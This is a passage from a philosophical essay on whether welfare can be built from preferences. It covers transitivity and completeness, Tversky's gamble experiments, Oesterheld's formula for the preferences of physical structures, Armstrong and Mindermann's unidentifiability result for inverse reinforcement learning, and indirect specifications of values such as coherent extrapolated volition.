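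The traditional argument that cyclic preferences are harmful also depends on the list. The Preferences entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for each swap she considers an improvement. If she starts with A, a dealer can give her C for it, then B for C, then A for B. She then has A again and 30 cents less, and the dealer can repeat the trades. The argument assumes that having A at the end is the same to her as having A at the beginning. That is reasonable for stamps, but Maurice could deny that staying at home after refusing the mountains is the same as staying at home after refusing Rome.

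In 1976 Donald Davidson gave another defence of transitivity, comparing preference to length. If "longer than" weren't transitive, we wouldn't know what it meant to measure length with a number, so we should interpret people's comparisons of length as transitive. Davidson thought the same about preference. If he is right, transitivity holds whatever people want, because we keep redescribing their preferences until it does. But then we learn nothing about Maurice from knowing that his preferences are transitive, and we still need to know his reasons to find the right description.

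Filipović suggests giving up the search for the right description and accepting that transitivity is a requirement in some areas of life and not in others. It might apply to Herb's investments but not to Maurice's holidays. This avoids the problem of empty requirements. A theorist stating a rule for all possible preferences would then need to know what people are choosing between, and perhaps why, before assuming that they have orderings.

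### Gaps in a ranking

Completeness is easier to doubt than transitivity. The same encyclopedia entry mentions somebody who can't say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. She may have a preference that she hasn't yet discovered, in which case careful thought will lead her to only one answer. She may have no settled preference, in which case thought could lead her to either answer. Or the two losses may be so different that no amount of thought would let her compare them.

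We can't give everyone a complete ranking by treating every gap in their preferences as a tie. Suppose that one of the town's residents prefers a heated pool to an unheated one, but can't compare either with the park. If we record both gaps as ties, she finds the heated pool exactly as good as the park, and the park exactly as good as the unheated pool. By transitivity, the two pools are then equally good for her, but she prefers the heated one. So we can't record both gaps as ties, and because her ranking is still incomplete, it can't be part of a profile of orderings.

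The town could ask the undecided resident to make up her mind. If she has an undiscovered preference, this is only a way of finding it. If she could go either way, the town would be helping to create the preference it then uses to decide what is good for her. If she can't compare the options at all, her answer won't express a preference. The theorist can instead write a rule that accepts incomplete rankings, but must then decide how the rule handles the gaps. If it ranks the park against the pool only when everyone can compare them, one undecided resident can prevent any verdict. If it ignores residents who can't compare them, it treats someone who finds the choice agonising like someone who doesn't care.

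### Do people's choices form cycles?

Differences too small to notice can also make indifference intransitive. Suppose someone who dislikes sweet coffee is offered a thousand cups, the first with no sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the cup before. She can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so she is indifferent between them, but she strongly prefers the first cup to the last.

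Tversky used unnoticeable differences to produce cycles in people's preferences in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He offered people five gambles and showed each gamble's chance of winning as a shaded part of a wheel, without a number.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
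| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The chances for neighbouring gambles look almost the same on the wheel, so Tversky expected people to choose the larger prize, preferring a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e. The difference in chances between a and e is easy to see, so he expected them to prefer e to a. He tested 18 students in a preliminary session, selected eight who seemed likely to behave this way, and had each choose between every pair 20 times. Most of the eight showed the pattern he expected. Because he selected them for it, the experiment shows that such cycles can occur but not how common they are.

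Even that conclusion is open to dispute, because people don't make the same choice every time. Tversky judged transitivity by which gamble each person chose more often. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed his data in 1985 and found that only one of the eight people violated transitivity in this sense by more than chance could explain.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, made a more basic objection. Suppose someone's ranking is x > y > z on a third of days, y > z > x on another third, and z > x > y on the rest. As in Condorcet's paradox, she then chooses x over y on two thirds of days, y over z on two thirds, and z over x on two thirds, although her ranking is transitive every day.

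To test whether people always have some transitive ranking, we have to look at the three frequencies together. A strict ranking can include at most two of the preferences x over y, y over z and z over x. So if p(x, y) is how often she chooses x over y, then

p(x, y) + p(y, z) + p(z, x) ≤ 2.

Someone who always chose in a cycle would score 3. Regenwetter and colleagues applied conditions of this kind to data from Tversky and many later studies. They also ran a new experiment in which 18 people chose repeatedly between gambles, including an updated version of Tversky's. They found the data largely compatible with preferences that vary but remain transitive.

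This result weakens the evidence for cycles but doesn't show that people's preferences are transitive. Someone whose preferences form a cycle, but who chooses the option they like less a third of the time, would also make each choice in the cycle two thirds of the time and score exactly 2. The result is also little help to a theorist who needs one ranking for each person. If a person's ranking changes from day to day, the theorist has to choose one of the rankings or combine them, and combining them by majority can produce the cycle again.

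In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked whether people themselves regard violations of the axioms as errors. Participants first said which of several axioms they wanted their choices to satisfy, with money depending on their answers, and then chose between lotteries. If their choices broke an axiom they had endorsed, they could reconsider. Many participants wanted to follow the axioms and revised their choices to fit them.

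This gives a preference theorist better support for the axioms than an argument about the meaning of "preference", because it comes from the people whose welfare is in question. But the experiment used lotteries over money, which leave little room for a reason like Maurice's. Someone who wants to remove a cycle also has to decide which choice to change, and her wish to be consistent doesn't settle that. If she prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, reversing any one of these preferences makes her ranking transitive, and each reversal puts a different option first.

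### Consistent preferences behind mistaken choices

Many economists respond to inconsistent choices by assuming that people have consistent underlying preferences that their choices don't always express. Fanciullo, in *On Sense and Preference*, calls this the latent preference approach. A person's latent preferences are those she would act on if she were perfectly rational, without miscalculations, false beliefs or weakness of will. A theorist who takes this approach can keep the axioms whatever people choose, by attributing any violation to a mistake.

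Fanciullo objects that latent preferences, like informed ones, are hard to discover, and that the real person might not care whether they are satisfied. *Choosing for the Right Reasons* (2023) identifies a related difficulty in two models that try to recover preferences from inconsistent choices. One assumes that people choose only what they can justify, and the other that they don't notice every option. Under either model, the same choices are often consistent with completely different preferences.

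Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, question whether there are any latent preferences to find. Suppose that a customer in a cafeteria takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. Even with perfect information, attention and self-control, he might feel more like eating cake when he sees it first, and this needn't involve any mistake in reasoning. If so, an economist would be wrong to say that he really prefers one of them and that the display leads him into error, because removing all his mistakes wouldn't produce a preference that is the same for both displays. Infante and colleagues argue that economists have assumed a consistent inner agent without explaining psychologically how people come to have one.

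Their criticism doesn't show that latent preferences never exist. If the customer takes the cake because he thinks the fruit is wax, correcting his mistake may well reveal a stable preference for fruit. But whether correcting mistakes leads to consistent preferences depends on how people's minds work, so a theorist can't answer that question by assuming the axioms.

### A ranking built from choices

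Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, do not assume that people's choices reflect a complete ranking. They consider what a person would choose from different lists and in different circumstances, such as the two cafeteria displays. On their main criterion, x is better for her than y if she never chooses y when x is available. If she sometimes chooses x and sometimes y when both are available, the criterion does not rank them.

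We can apply this to Maurice by supposing he would choose Rome from all three options. He never chooses mountaineering when Rome is available, so Rome ranks above mountaineering. He never chooses home when mountaineering is available, so mountaineering ranks above home. He chooses home over Rome when those are the only options, but Rome when mountaineering is also available, so neither ranks above the other. This ranking can't be a cycle, because if each of the three options ranked below another, he couldn't choose any of them when all three were available. But it isn't complete, because home and Rome are unranked. It also isn't transitive, because Rome ranks above mountaineering and mountaineering above home, but Rome doesn't rank above home.

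Anyone can state this criterion before observing any choices, and it needs no axioms about preferences. But it may rank very few options, because each new circumstance in which somebody chooses differently can remove a comparison but cannot add one. Bernheim and Rangel therefore let the theorist disregard some choices, for example when there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options.

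That exception doesn't help with the polite guest. When other people are present, she never takes the large slice if a smaller one is available, so the criterion ranks it as the worst slice for her, although she would enjoy it most. When she is alone, she takes the large slice, and if we include those choices too, the criterion no longer ranks any two of the slices. She understood her options on both occasions. To conclude that the large slice would be best for her if her host handed it to her, we have to know that she chose a smaller one out of politeness.

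## Can a formula say which preferences a physical being has?

A rule over preference profiles starts from a list of people and a ranking for each. If the world contains only physical objects, it doesn't come with such a list. The polite guest who took a smaller slice of cake is a large collection of atoms, and so are the cake, her left hand and the whole party around the table. It is obvious to us that the guest has preferences and the cake doesn't, so the rule leaves this difference out. A complete theory has to determine which of these collections belong on the list and what each of them prefers.

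Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, tries to supply this missing part with a formula. He objects that earlier formal versions of utilitarianism, such as Harsanyi's, treat agents as if they existed outside the physical world with their goals already specified. That is reasonable for a board game, where the players aren't pieces on the board and the rules define winning. But people are part of the world they have preferences about, and their preferences result from physical processes in their bodies.

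### A world made of cells

Oesterheld replaces real physics with a much simpler generalised cellular automaton. The world is a set of cells C, and each cell is always in one of a finite set of states S, such as black or white. A fixed rule d turns each state of the whole world into the next one. Applying d repeatedly to a starting state gives the world's entire history, h.

The objects in this world are called structures. A structure is any finite set of cells, together with each cell's state at a given moment. This definition is so broad that a three-by-three grid contains 2⁹ − 1 = 511 structures at every moment, one for each non-empty set of cells. These include single cells and scattered groups with nothing in common.

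Oesterheld puts every structure on the list and relies on the formula to give the meaningless ones no influence. He doesn't first pick out the agents with a test such as being alive, conscious or a person, because he thinks these all-or-nothing notions are very difficult to define for physical systems.

In this setting, a preference is a utility function u that assigns a number to each possible history. A structure can therefore have preferences about the distant past or the far side of the grid, as well as its own future.

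### From a structure to its goals

To learn the goals of a very odd organism, Oesterheld suggests putting it in different surroundings and watching what it does to them. If some quantity goes up each time, the organism may want more of it. But we wouldn't conclude that it wants to increase entropy, because entropy increases almost everywhere anyway. We would also be suspicious of a very complicated goal that fit everything the organism did.

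Bayes' theorem combines these considerations. Let str@i mean that the structure str exists at time i. The importance of the goal u to the structure is then

P(u | str@i) = P(str@i | u) × P(u) / P(str@i).

P(u) is the prior probability of goal u, before we look at the structure. P(str@i | u) is the probability that somebody who wanted to maximise u would choose this structure for that place and time. P(str@i) is the structure's overall probability, which we get by summing P(str@i | u) × P(u) over all possible goals.

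Oesterheld accepts that a purely physical world contains no "true intentions" for these probabilities to be about, so he stipulates that a structure "has the goal u" if u was the goal of a hypothetical entity that chose the structure. For example, people who want a steady temperature install thermostats, so a steady temperature is a plausible goal for a thermostat.

Suppose somebody who wanted u would choose a certain structure with probability 0.5, and somebody who didn't would choose it with probability 0.05. The table shows the posterior probability of u for two priors.

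| Prior for u | Structure exists and the goal is u | Structure exists and the goal is not u | Posterior for u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 | 0.1/0.14 ≈ 0.71 |
| 0.02 | 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 | 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.049 | 0.01/0.059 ≈ 0.17 |

The being has the same structure in both rows, and that structure favours u by ten to one. Yet u matters about four times as much to the being in the first row as in the second. If the structure were equally likely under every goal, as in the entropy example, the posterior would equal the prior.

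### Adding everything up

A structure's welfare is the sum of its possible utilities, each multiplied by its posterior probability:

U(str@i) = Σᵤ P(u | str@i) × u(h).

Oesterheld says that there is no actual utility for us to discover beyond the weighted sum, even though the sum looks like the expected value of an unknown quantity.

To get the value of the whole history, we add up the welfare of every structure at every moment:

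Σᵢ Σ_str U(str@i).

A theorist can write this formula down without knowing anything about who lives in the world, because its input is a history of cells rather than a profile of preferences.

The result depends heavily on the priors, and changing them can reverse which history is better even if the structures stay the same. Suppose the structure in the table either wants u or is indifferent to everything, with indifference counted as a utility of 0 for every history. We can choose a history in which u has the value 1, or one in which u has the value 0 but another structure has a welfare of 0.5. If the prior that the structure wants u is 0.2, the first history is better, with an expected welfare of 0.71 against 0.5. If the prior is 0.02, the first history's expected welfare falls to 0.17 and the second is better.

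### What the formula leaves open

Oesterheld calls the priors "ultimately subjective" and leaves them blank in the formula for somebody to fill in. He suggests a prior devised by Ray Solomonoff, which makes a goal less probable the longer its shortest description in some programming language. In the standard version, each extra binary digit halves the probability, so a description between three and four digits longer reduces a prior from 0.2 to 0.02. Switching to another programming language could easily change the length by that much.

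This matters more here than it might in ordinary statistics, where further evidence can correct a prior. The structure is all the evidence there will ever be, and no fact about its true goal could prove one prior right and another wrong. Choosing a prior therefore amounts to deciding how much different goals count. Oesterheld says the prior need not exclude goals for being evil or banal. Simplicity looks like a neutral standard, but the wish for a temperature of 20 degrees has a much shorter description than the wish for a just society, so a preference theorist would have to explain why the temperature wish should start with a higher weight.

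The likelihood P(str@i | u) also has a gap, because it refers to what an approximately rational chooser would do. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational person should consider only what her choice would cause or also what it would be evidence of. Choosers on different sides of this dispute might pick different structures for the same goal, so the formula can't be complete until somebody settles the dispute or at least picks a side.

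Oesterheld also sets aside the problem of putting different structures' utilities on a common scale.

The sums may also not have a value. There are uncountably many possible utility functions, but Solomonoff's prior assigns zero probability to those that no computer could calculate, which leaves only countably many. The sum over times and structures is harder. If a world lasts forever and gains 1 unit of welfare at every step, its total is infinite, and so is the total of a world that gains 2. Oesterheld proposes comparing such histories by adding up the differences between them, which here are 1 at every step in favour of the second world. In other cases the answer can depend on the order in which we add the terms, and some pairs of histories may not be comparable.

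Overlapping structures cause another difficulty. Suppose the structure in the table has ten neighbouring cells that make no difference to u or to any other goal it might have. Adding any combination of these cells gives a new structure with the same posterior of 0.71. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to include or leave out the ten cells, so the formula counts what looks like a single agent 1,024 times. It would count an identical agent with only five such neighbours 32 times. The same problem arises for the guest, because the guest minus one hair is also a structure. A theorist could count only one structure from each overlapping group, but she would then need a rule for where an agent ends.

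### The intentional stance

Oesterheld describes his method as a reversal of what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance. Someone who takes this stance towards an object treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Oesterheld starts with the object and uses Bayes' theorem to infer its goals.

The intentional stance has a clear advantage as a definition of preference for a theorist who wants to specify welfare in advance, because it applies to humans, animals and unfamiliar creatures alike, and she doesn't need to know what they are made of. Its main drawback is that it assumes rationality. In *Towards a Formalization of Hedonic Well-being in Physicalist World Models*, Oesterheld tries to define happiness as believing that one's preferences are satisfied. He finds the assumption of rationality inadequate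 for identifying beliefs, and instead works out what someone believes from the information stored in their body and brain.

His example is a driver called Bob, who knows accident statistics that imply he has a 0.01 per cent chance of dying in a car crash next year. Like most people, Bob thinks he drives better than average, and he puts the chance at 0.0001 per cent. If we assume Bob believes what his information supports, we will overestimate the risk he thinks he faces by a factor of 100, and we will think he is less happy than he is.

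Oesterheld thinks that, for preferences, the same assumption works well enough to avoid immediate refutation. But it is hard to get someone's preferences right while getting their beliefs wrong. Suppose Bob doesn't bother with a seat belt because he underestimates the danger. If we assume he judges the danger correctly, we have to conclude he doesn't much mind dying.

### Goals or mistakes?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that if we don't assume people are rational, we can't learn from their behaviour both what they want and how they go wrong without making other assumptions. They write about inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning concerned with inferring what people want from what they do, partly so that machines can help them get it.

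Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function gives each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1. The planner turns any reward function into behaviour, and it contains all the person's rationality and biases. We can observe only the behaviour, p(R). Armstrong and Mindermann assume that we already know exactly what the person would do in every situation, so we could learn nothing more by watching her.

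Suppose that one of the town's residents always votes for the park over the pool. At least three explanations fit.

| Explanation | Reward for voting park | Reward for voting pool | How she chooses | Her vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants the park | 1 | 0 | Highest reward | Park |
| She wants the pool | −1 | 0 | Lowest reward | Park |
| She has no preference | 0 | 0 | Always votes for the park | Park |

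The first row has a planner that maximises R, and the second has a planner that minimises −R. They always produce the same behaviour, because the action that scores highest under R scores lowest under −R. More generally, if any planner p and reward function R explain someone's behaviour, so do −p and −R, where −p treats every reward function as if it were its negative.

More generally, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour when given that reward function, since a planner could ignore the reward function. So if the town's residents vote park, pool and pool, their preferences could be in any of the eight rows of the town's table. For example, if each of them votes for the option they want less, the majority wants the park.

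A helper who doesn't know the reward function also can't protect herself by acting cautiously. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues which implies that, whatever she does, some reward function makes her loss at least half the worst possible loss.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

It seems absurd that people would systematically pursue the opposite of what they want. Scientists usually reject contrived explanations in favor of simpler ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it.

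By this measure, reversing both the planner and the reward function adds hardly anything, since it takes only two minus signs. It also isn't clear which explanation should have the minus signs, because a programmer who thinks in terms of minimising a loss function would write the second row of the table first and reverse it to get the first row.

Some other odd explanations are as simple as an explanation can be. Any explanation of someone's behaviour contains enough information to reproduce that behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than a plain description of what she does. Three explanations add almost nothing to such a description:

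- She has no goals and just behaves in this way.
- She gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She gets a reward of −1 for doing whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The first explanation implies that nothing is good or bad for her, the second that she never makes a mistake, and the third that everything she does is a mistake.

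Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that any explanation we would find reasonable is more complex than these. They don't prove this, which would be hard without a precise definition of "reasonable", but they give several arguments. A reasonable explanation has to include detailed information about people's biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The explanation has to specify how large this bias is for each person and product, which we can't learn from a description of behaviour alone.

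Judgements about what is irrational also differ between cultures and between individuals. In a study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. So an explanation of someone's behaviour in terms of goals and mistakes also reflects the views of whoever decided what was a mistake.

If the conjecture is right, favoring simpler explanations leads us away from the one we want. If the conjecture is wrong, we still can't use simplicity to determine whether the resident wants the park or the pool, because the proof about minus signs doesn't depend on the conjecture.

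Oesterheld's formula avoids this problem by assuming that the hypothetical chooser always tries to promote u and is approximately rational. This assumption excludes planners like −p, and with them the reversed explanations. But it also means that systematic mistakes count as evidence about goals, as in the case of Bob and his seat belt.

### Replies

Armstrong and Mindermann consider other measures of simplicity. We might penalise programs that take a long time to run, but a planner that ignores its reward function runs about as fast as a program that just produces the behaviour. We might require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, which excludes the three explanations in the list. But we could use one of them for half of all situations and another for the rest, which would let us divide the complexity between planner and reward function in any proportion we like.

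A more promising reply is to look inside the agent as well as at her behaviour. In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house. Bob can beat her only with four tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, so the hand ends and the winner takes the money. She might want the money and expect to win because she has calculated the odds from her cards. Or she might want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and expect him to win because he has been so confident.

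If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code to see whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But we would have to trust that a variable labelled "probability of winning" stands for that probability. A human brain has no labels, so somebody has to decide which patterns of activity represent winning, money or Bob.

The inside of a mind matters even more in a case from Brian Tomasik, an essayist on utilitarianism. In *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, Tomasik (2006) imagines an artificial mind in which a signal from the emotional centre changes sign on its way to the centre that controls behaviour, so the creature seeks out suffering. This is a physical version of the minimising planner, and an observer who saw only the behaviour would conclude that the creature wants to suffer. Tomasik would give most weight to what the emotional centre registered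 and stop the suffering. To do so, he has to decide that the emotional centre represents the creature's preferences better than the centre that controls its behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann think the problem can be solved with what they call normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People often agree about what someone else wants and where that person goes wrong. Since observation and simplicity can't produce this agreement, people must already share such assumptions. The theorem shows that a theorist who wants to derive preferences from behaviour has to state these assumptions as part of her theory, but it doesn't show that they are false or arbitrary.

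One way to avoid spelling them out is to learn from examples. As a pragmatic response to the theorem, *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting people's behaviour on tasks for which somebody already knows or can label the reward, and training a model to infer rewards directly from behaviour. For instance, we might pay people for their points in a game, note the mistakes they typically make, and allow for similar mistakes elsewhere. This could work well when the new task resembles the old ones. But it assumes that the players really wanted the points, and that they make the same kinds of mistakes when choosing a career as when playing a game.

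In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) examine how accurate our assumptions about planners need to be. They note that psychologists have helped build more realistic models, such as models of people who are impatient or handle risk badly, and that in one empirical study better models led to smaller errors about what people wanted. But they don't expect any model to capture human behaviour perfectly, except possibly in very narrow areas, so they study which deviations from a model leave its conclusions about preferences intact. This is somewhat encouraging for a preference theorist, who may not need a complete theory of human irrationality, though she does need one that is right wherever an error would change its conclusions about preferences.

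### What rational behaviour reveals

Even if we knew that someone was rational, her behaviour might not show exactly what she wanted. Suppose a woman climbs a hill every Sunday, looks at the view from the top and goes home. She could instead stay at home, which is worth 0 to her. Two reward functions explain the climb equally well.

| | Climbing | Seeing the view | Total for a clear day | Total in fog | In fog she |
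|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She loves the view | −1 | 3 | 2 | −1 | stays at home |
| She loves climbing | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | climbs |

We can get from the first row to the second by moving 3 units of reward from the view to the climb that leads to it. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the general form of this ambiguity. Let r(s, a) be the reward for taking action a in state s, let p(s′ | s, a) be the probability that this leads to state s′, and let β be the factor by which the person discounts the next period. Then for any function h that assigns numbers to states,

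rₕ(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s)

explains her behaviour exactly as well as r does. In the example β is 1, and h is 3 at the top of the hill and 0 elsewhere. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) includes a theorem that, under the standard model of noisy but rational choice, this is the full extent of the ambiguity.

The two reward functions do predict different behaviour in fog, when climbing no longer leads to a view. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Haoyang Cao and colleagues that two sufficiently different environments can determine the rewards up to a constant. So if we know the woman is rational and can watch her on both clear and foggy Sundays, we can find out whether she likes the climb. But we could not distinguish R with a maximising planner from −R with a minimising one, however many Sundays we watched, because both predict the same behaviour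 in every kind of weather.

Irregular attention causes a similar problem when people compare options directly. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models choices as depending on the value of the options, how much attention the person gives them, and any default she falls back on. Suppose a resident picks the pool over the park 75 per cent of the time. In this model, the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.75/0.25) or about 1.1, equals her attention multiplied by the difference in value, plus the default.

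| Value of pool minus value of park | Attention | Default in favour of pool | Log-odds of choosing pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 2.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.1 |
| −1 | 1 | 2.1 | 1.1 |

In the last row she would be better off with the park but tends to choose the pool anyway, perhaps because it comes first on the ballot. Asking her the same question a thousand more times would give us a more accurate figure than 75 per cent, but wouldn't help us choose between the rows. If we knew she had no default, we could tell which option she valued more, but not by how much.

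For some purposes these ambiguities don't matter. Instead of trying to recover a player's exact rewards, *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) looks for rewards that would lead to approximately the same strategic behaviour. An engineer who wants to predict where the woman will be on a clear Sunday can use either row of the first table. But a theory of welfare must also determine whether taking a cable car would be good for her, and the two rows imply opposite answers.

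When several reward functions fit the evidence, we could choose cautiously. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, recommend the option that does best in the worst case across all of them. Suppose a free cable car takes the woman to the top, and the ride itself is worth nothing to her. Taking it gives her 3 if she loves the view and 0 if she loves climbing. Climbing gives her 2 either way, so on this approach we should let her climb. The method is useful when only a few explanations remain. But if R and −R are both still possible, whatever is good for her under one is equally bad for her under the other, and we can't use the method to decide whether to help or hinder her.

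### Thermostats and bacteria

A formula that assigns preferences to physical objects may assign them to too many. On a personal website, niplav (2023) objects that if behaviour is all that matters, every physical system has preferences, and a system that has come to rest has apparently satisfied its preferences. Evolution also behaves somewhat like an agent that wants more copies of DNA, but niplav doubts that we have to spend our resources on copying and storing DNA.

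Oesterheld's formula avoids part of this objection. Almost any round object would roll downhill, so a ball's structure is little evidence that somebody chose it to get something to the bottom. But very few arrangements of matter keep a room at a steady temperature, and somebody who wanted a steady temperature might well choose a thermostat. The thermostat's goal also has a short description, so Solomonoff's prior favours that goal. The formula may therefore assign the thermostat a high posterior for a single clear goal, while spreading a person's posterior over many complicated ones.

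Structures that serve no purpose could also be a problem. Oesterheld intends them to have high posteriors only for utility functions that are indifferent between all histories. But suppose that each of 10,000 meaningless structures has a posterior of 0.001 for some simple goal. Together they give that goal a weight of 10, compared with 0.71 for the structure in the first example. A grid of only 20 cells contains more than a million structures, so these small posteriors could easily decide the total. Oesterheld acknowledges that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate comparisons between histories. This is difficult to check because no computer could carry out the whole calculation.

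Tomasik accepts that simple systems might count. He asks whether a thermostat prefers the room to be at 22.5 degrees, a computer prefers to keep running, or a knee prefers to jerk when a hammer taps it. We normally reserve the word "preference" for agents, especially conscious ones, but he sees no sharp boundary around either group. Animals and people also use sensors and actions to keep themselves in a steady state, so he thinks we can regard them as very complicated thermostats. He finds it natural to give even a household thermostat an "extremely tiny weight" unless we set a minimum standard of complexity.

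Tomasik would rather thwart ten million thermostats than let one mouse shiver for 30 seconds. Oesterheld's formula by itself wouldn't support that judgement. If utilities run from 0 to 1 and each thermostat has a posterior probability of 0.9 for its goal, thwarting all ten million reduces welfare by 9 million units at each moment, while the mouse can lose at most 1. To agree with Tomasik, we would have to multiply each thermostat's welfare by less than one nine-millionth.

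Tomasik suggests that a system's complexity adds to its moral weight, which would increase the mouse's weight. But Solomonoff's prior tends to reduce the weight of complex creatures, because they usually have complex goals. Tomasik also mentions that plants and bacteria might dominate the total without some weighting for the capacities of brains, and he worries that even smaller physical processes might do so because there are so many of them.

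Tomasik considers two other grounds for giving something weight, its degree of consciousness and its degree of agency, and thinks either might be enough. The two grounds pick out different things. A company pursues profit strategically, so it has some agency, but he is currently inclined not to care about companies apart from the people in them. He is more willing to care about intelligent aliens without consciousness, and suspects this is because he finds it easier to imagine being an alien than a corporation. He writes that how widely to extend the idea of preference is "up to our hearts to decide".

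That answer means that the formula can't determine whose preferences count, so we have to choose. That choice also affects what we should build. Oesterheld's total includes every structure that ever exists, so we could raise it by manufacturing billions of thermostats and setting them to the current temperature. A theorist who finds this ridiculous can add a weight for consciousness. She would then need to know which physical systems are conscious, and she can't learn that from their preferences.

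## Can human values be specified by description before they are observed?

We can refer to a person without knowing who they are. Someone who has never looked inside a room can speak of "the tallest person in the room," and if Ann is the tallest, she is the person they meant. A preference theorist could try to specify people's values in the same way, by describing a method for finding out what people want and stipulating that their values are whatever that method leads to.

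Most discussion of indirect specification concerns goals for machines, because an engineer has to write down a machine's goal before she knows everything people want. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the approach indirect normativity. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* gives the example of specifying values as whatever a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. In *Indirect decision theory*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano offers a version for one person, defining the utility of a world as how good he would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection.

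A description can have a definite answer that nobody can work out. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog post about these proposals, compares them to defining a number as "the number of primes less than 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰". That definition is as exact as "the number of primes less than 30", which is ten, but nobody could count the primes below the larger number one by one.

A description of someone's values is more like "the tallest person in the room" than "prime number", because what it picks out depends on facts about the world. It can also pick out nothing. "The tallest person in the room" picks out nobody if the room is empty or if Ann and Bob are tied for the greatest height. Similarly, if reflection could lead someone to either of two conclusions, "what she would want after reflection" doesn't pick out either of them. The wording matters too, since Bob may be taller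 than Ann only with his shoes on.

Three well-known proposals fix different things in advance:

| Proposal | Fixed in advance | Left to be found |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | How to improve people's wishes and combine them | What everyone's improved wishes would be |
| Christiano's formalisation | A person and a setting in which to reflect | What that person would conclude |
| Assistance games | The preferences a user might have, how likely each is, and how they affect her behaviour | Which of those preferences she has |

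### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and must choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is to take A, but his "volition" is to have B. A theorist who uses informed preferences would also count B as Fred's preference.

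The case is easy because knowing where the diamond was would not otherwise change Fred. But if Fred were a hunter-gatherer who had never heard of computers, he would need years of education to say what he would want a very powerful machine to do, and his answer might depend on how those years went.

Yudkowsky proposes that a machine should work out what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. The machine would start from detailed information about people's brains, so the programmers wouldn't need to know anyone's wishes.

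Each part of the description makes a different correction. Knowing more leads Fred to the right box. Thinking faster helps someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks but would see a simpler way after another week of thought. Growing up together matters because people form their views partly by talking to each other, which a prediction of what each person would conclude alone would leave out.

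The remaining correction concerns the kind of person Fred wants to be. Suppose he decides to kill a man called Steve out of hatred, but tells himself he is protecting others. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he hated Steve less, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky therefore doesn't count the killing as part of Fred's volition. Harsanyi excluded malicious preferences by appealing to his own moral view, whereas this correction relies on Fred's own objection to hatred. The correction therefore might not remove the hatred of a man who was proud of it.

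Combining the corrected wishes takes further rules. Yudkowsky rejects a simple majority vote, and says that a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference of 60 per cent. He doesn't give a formula, but suppose we multiply the percentage of people by the strength of their preference, and halve the result if the preference is muddled. If the larger group's preference has a strength of 1, it scores 60 × 1 × ½ = 30. The smaller group scores 10 × 5 = 50 if its preference has a strength of 5, but only 20 if the strength is 2. To apply any such rule, the machine needs a common scale for different people's preferences, which, as we have seen, the preferences don't supply.

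Yudkowsky also wants it to be easier for people's future wishes to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He doubts this would justify filling people's lives with cheesecake today, but thinks it would probably justify stopping anyone from destroying existing cheesecake. If people's wishes are too unpredictable or contradictory, an early version of the machine should call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing.

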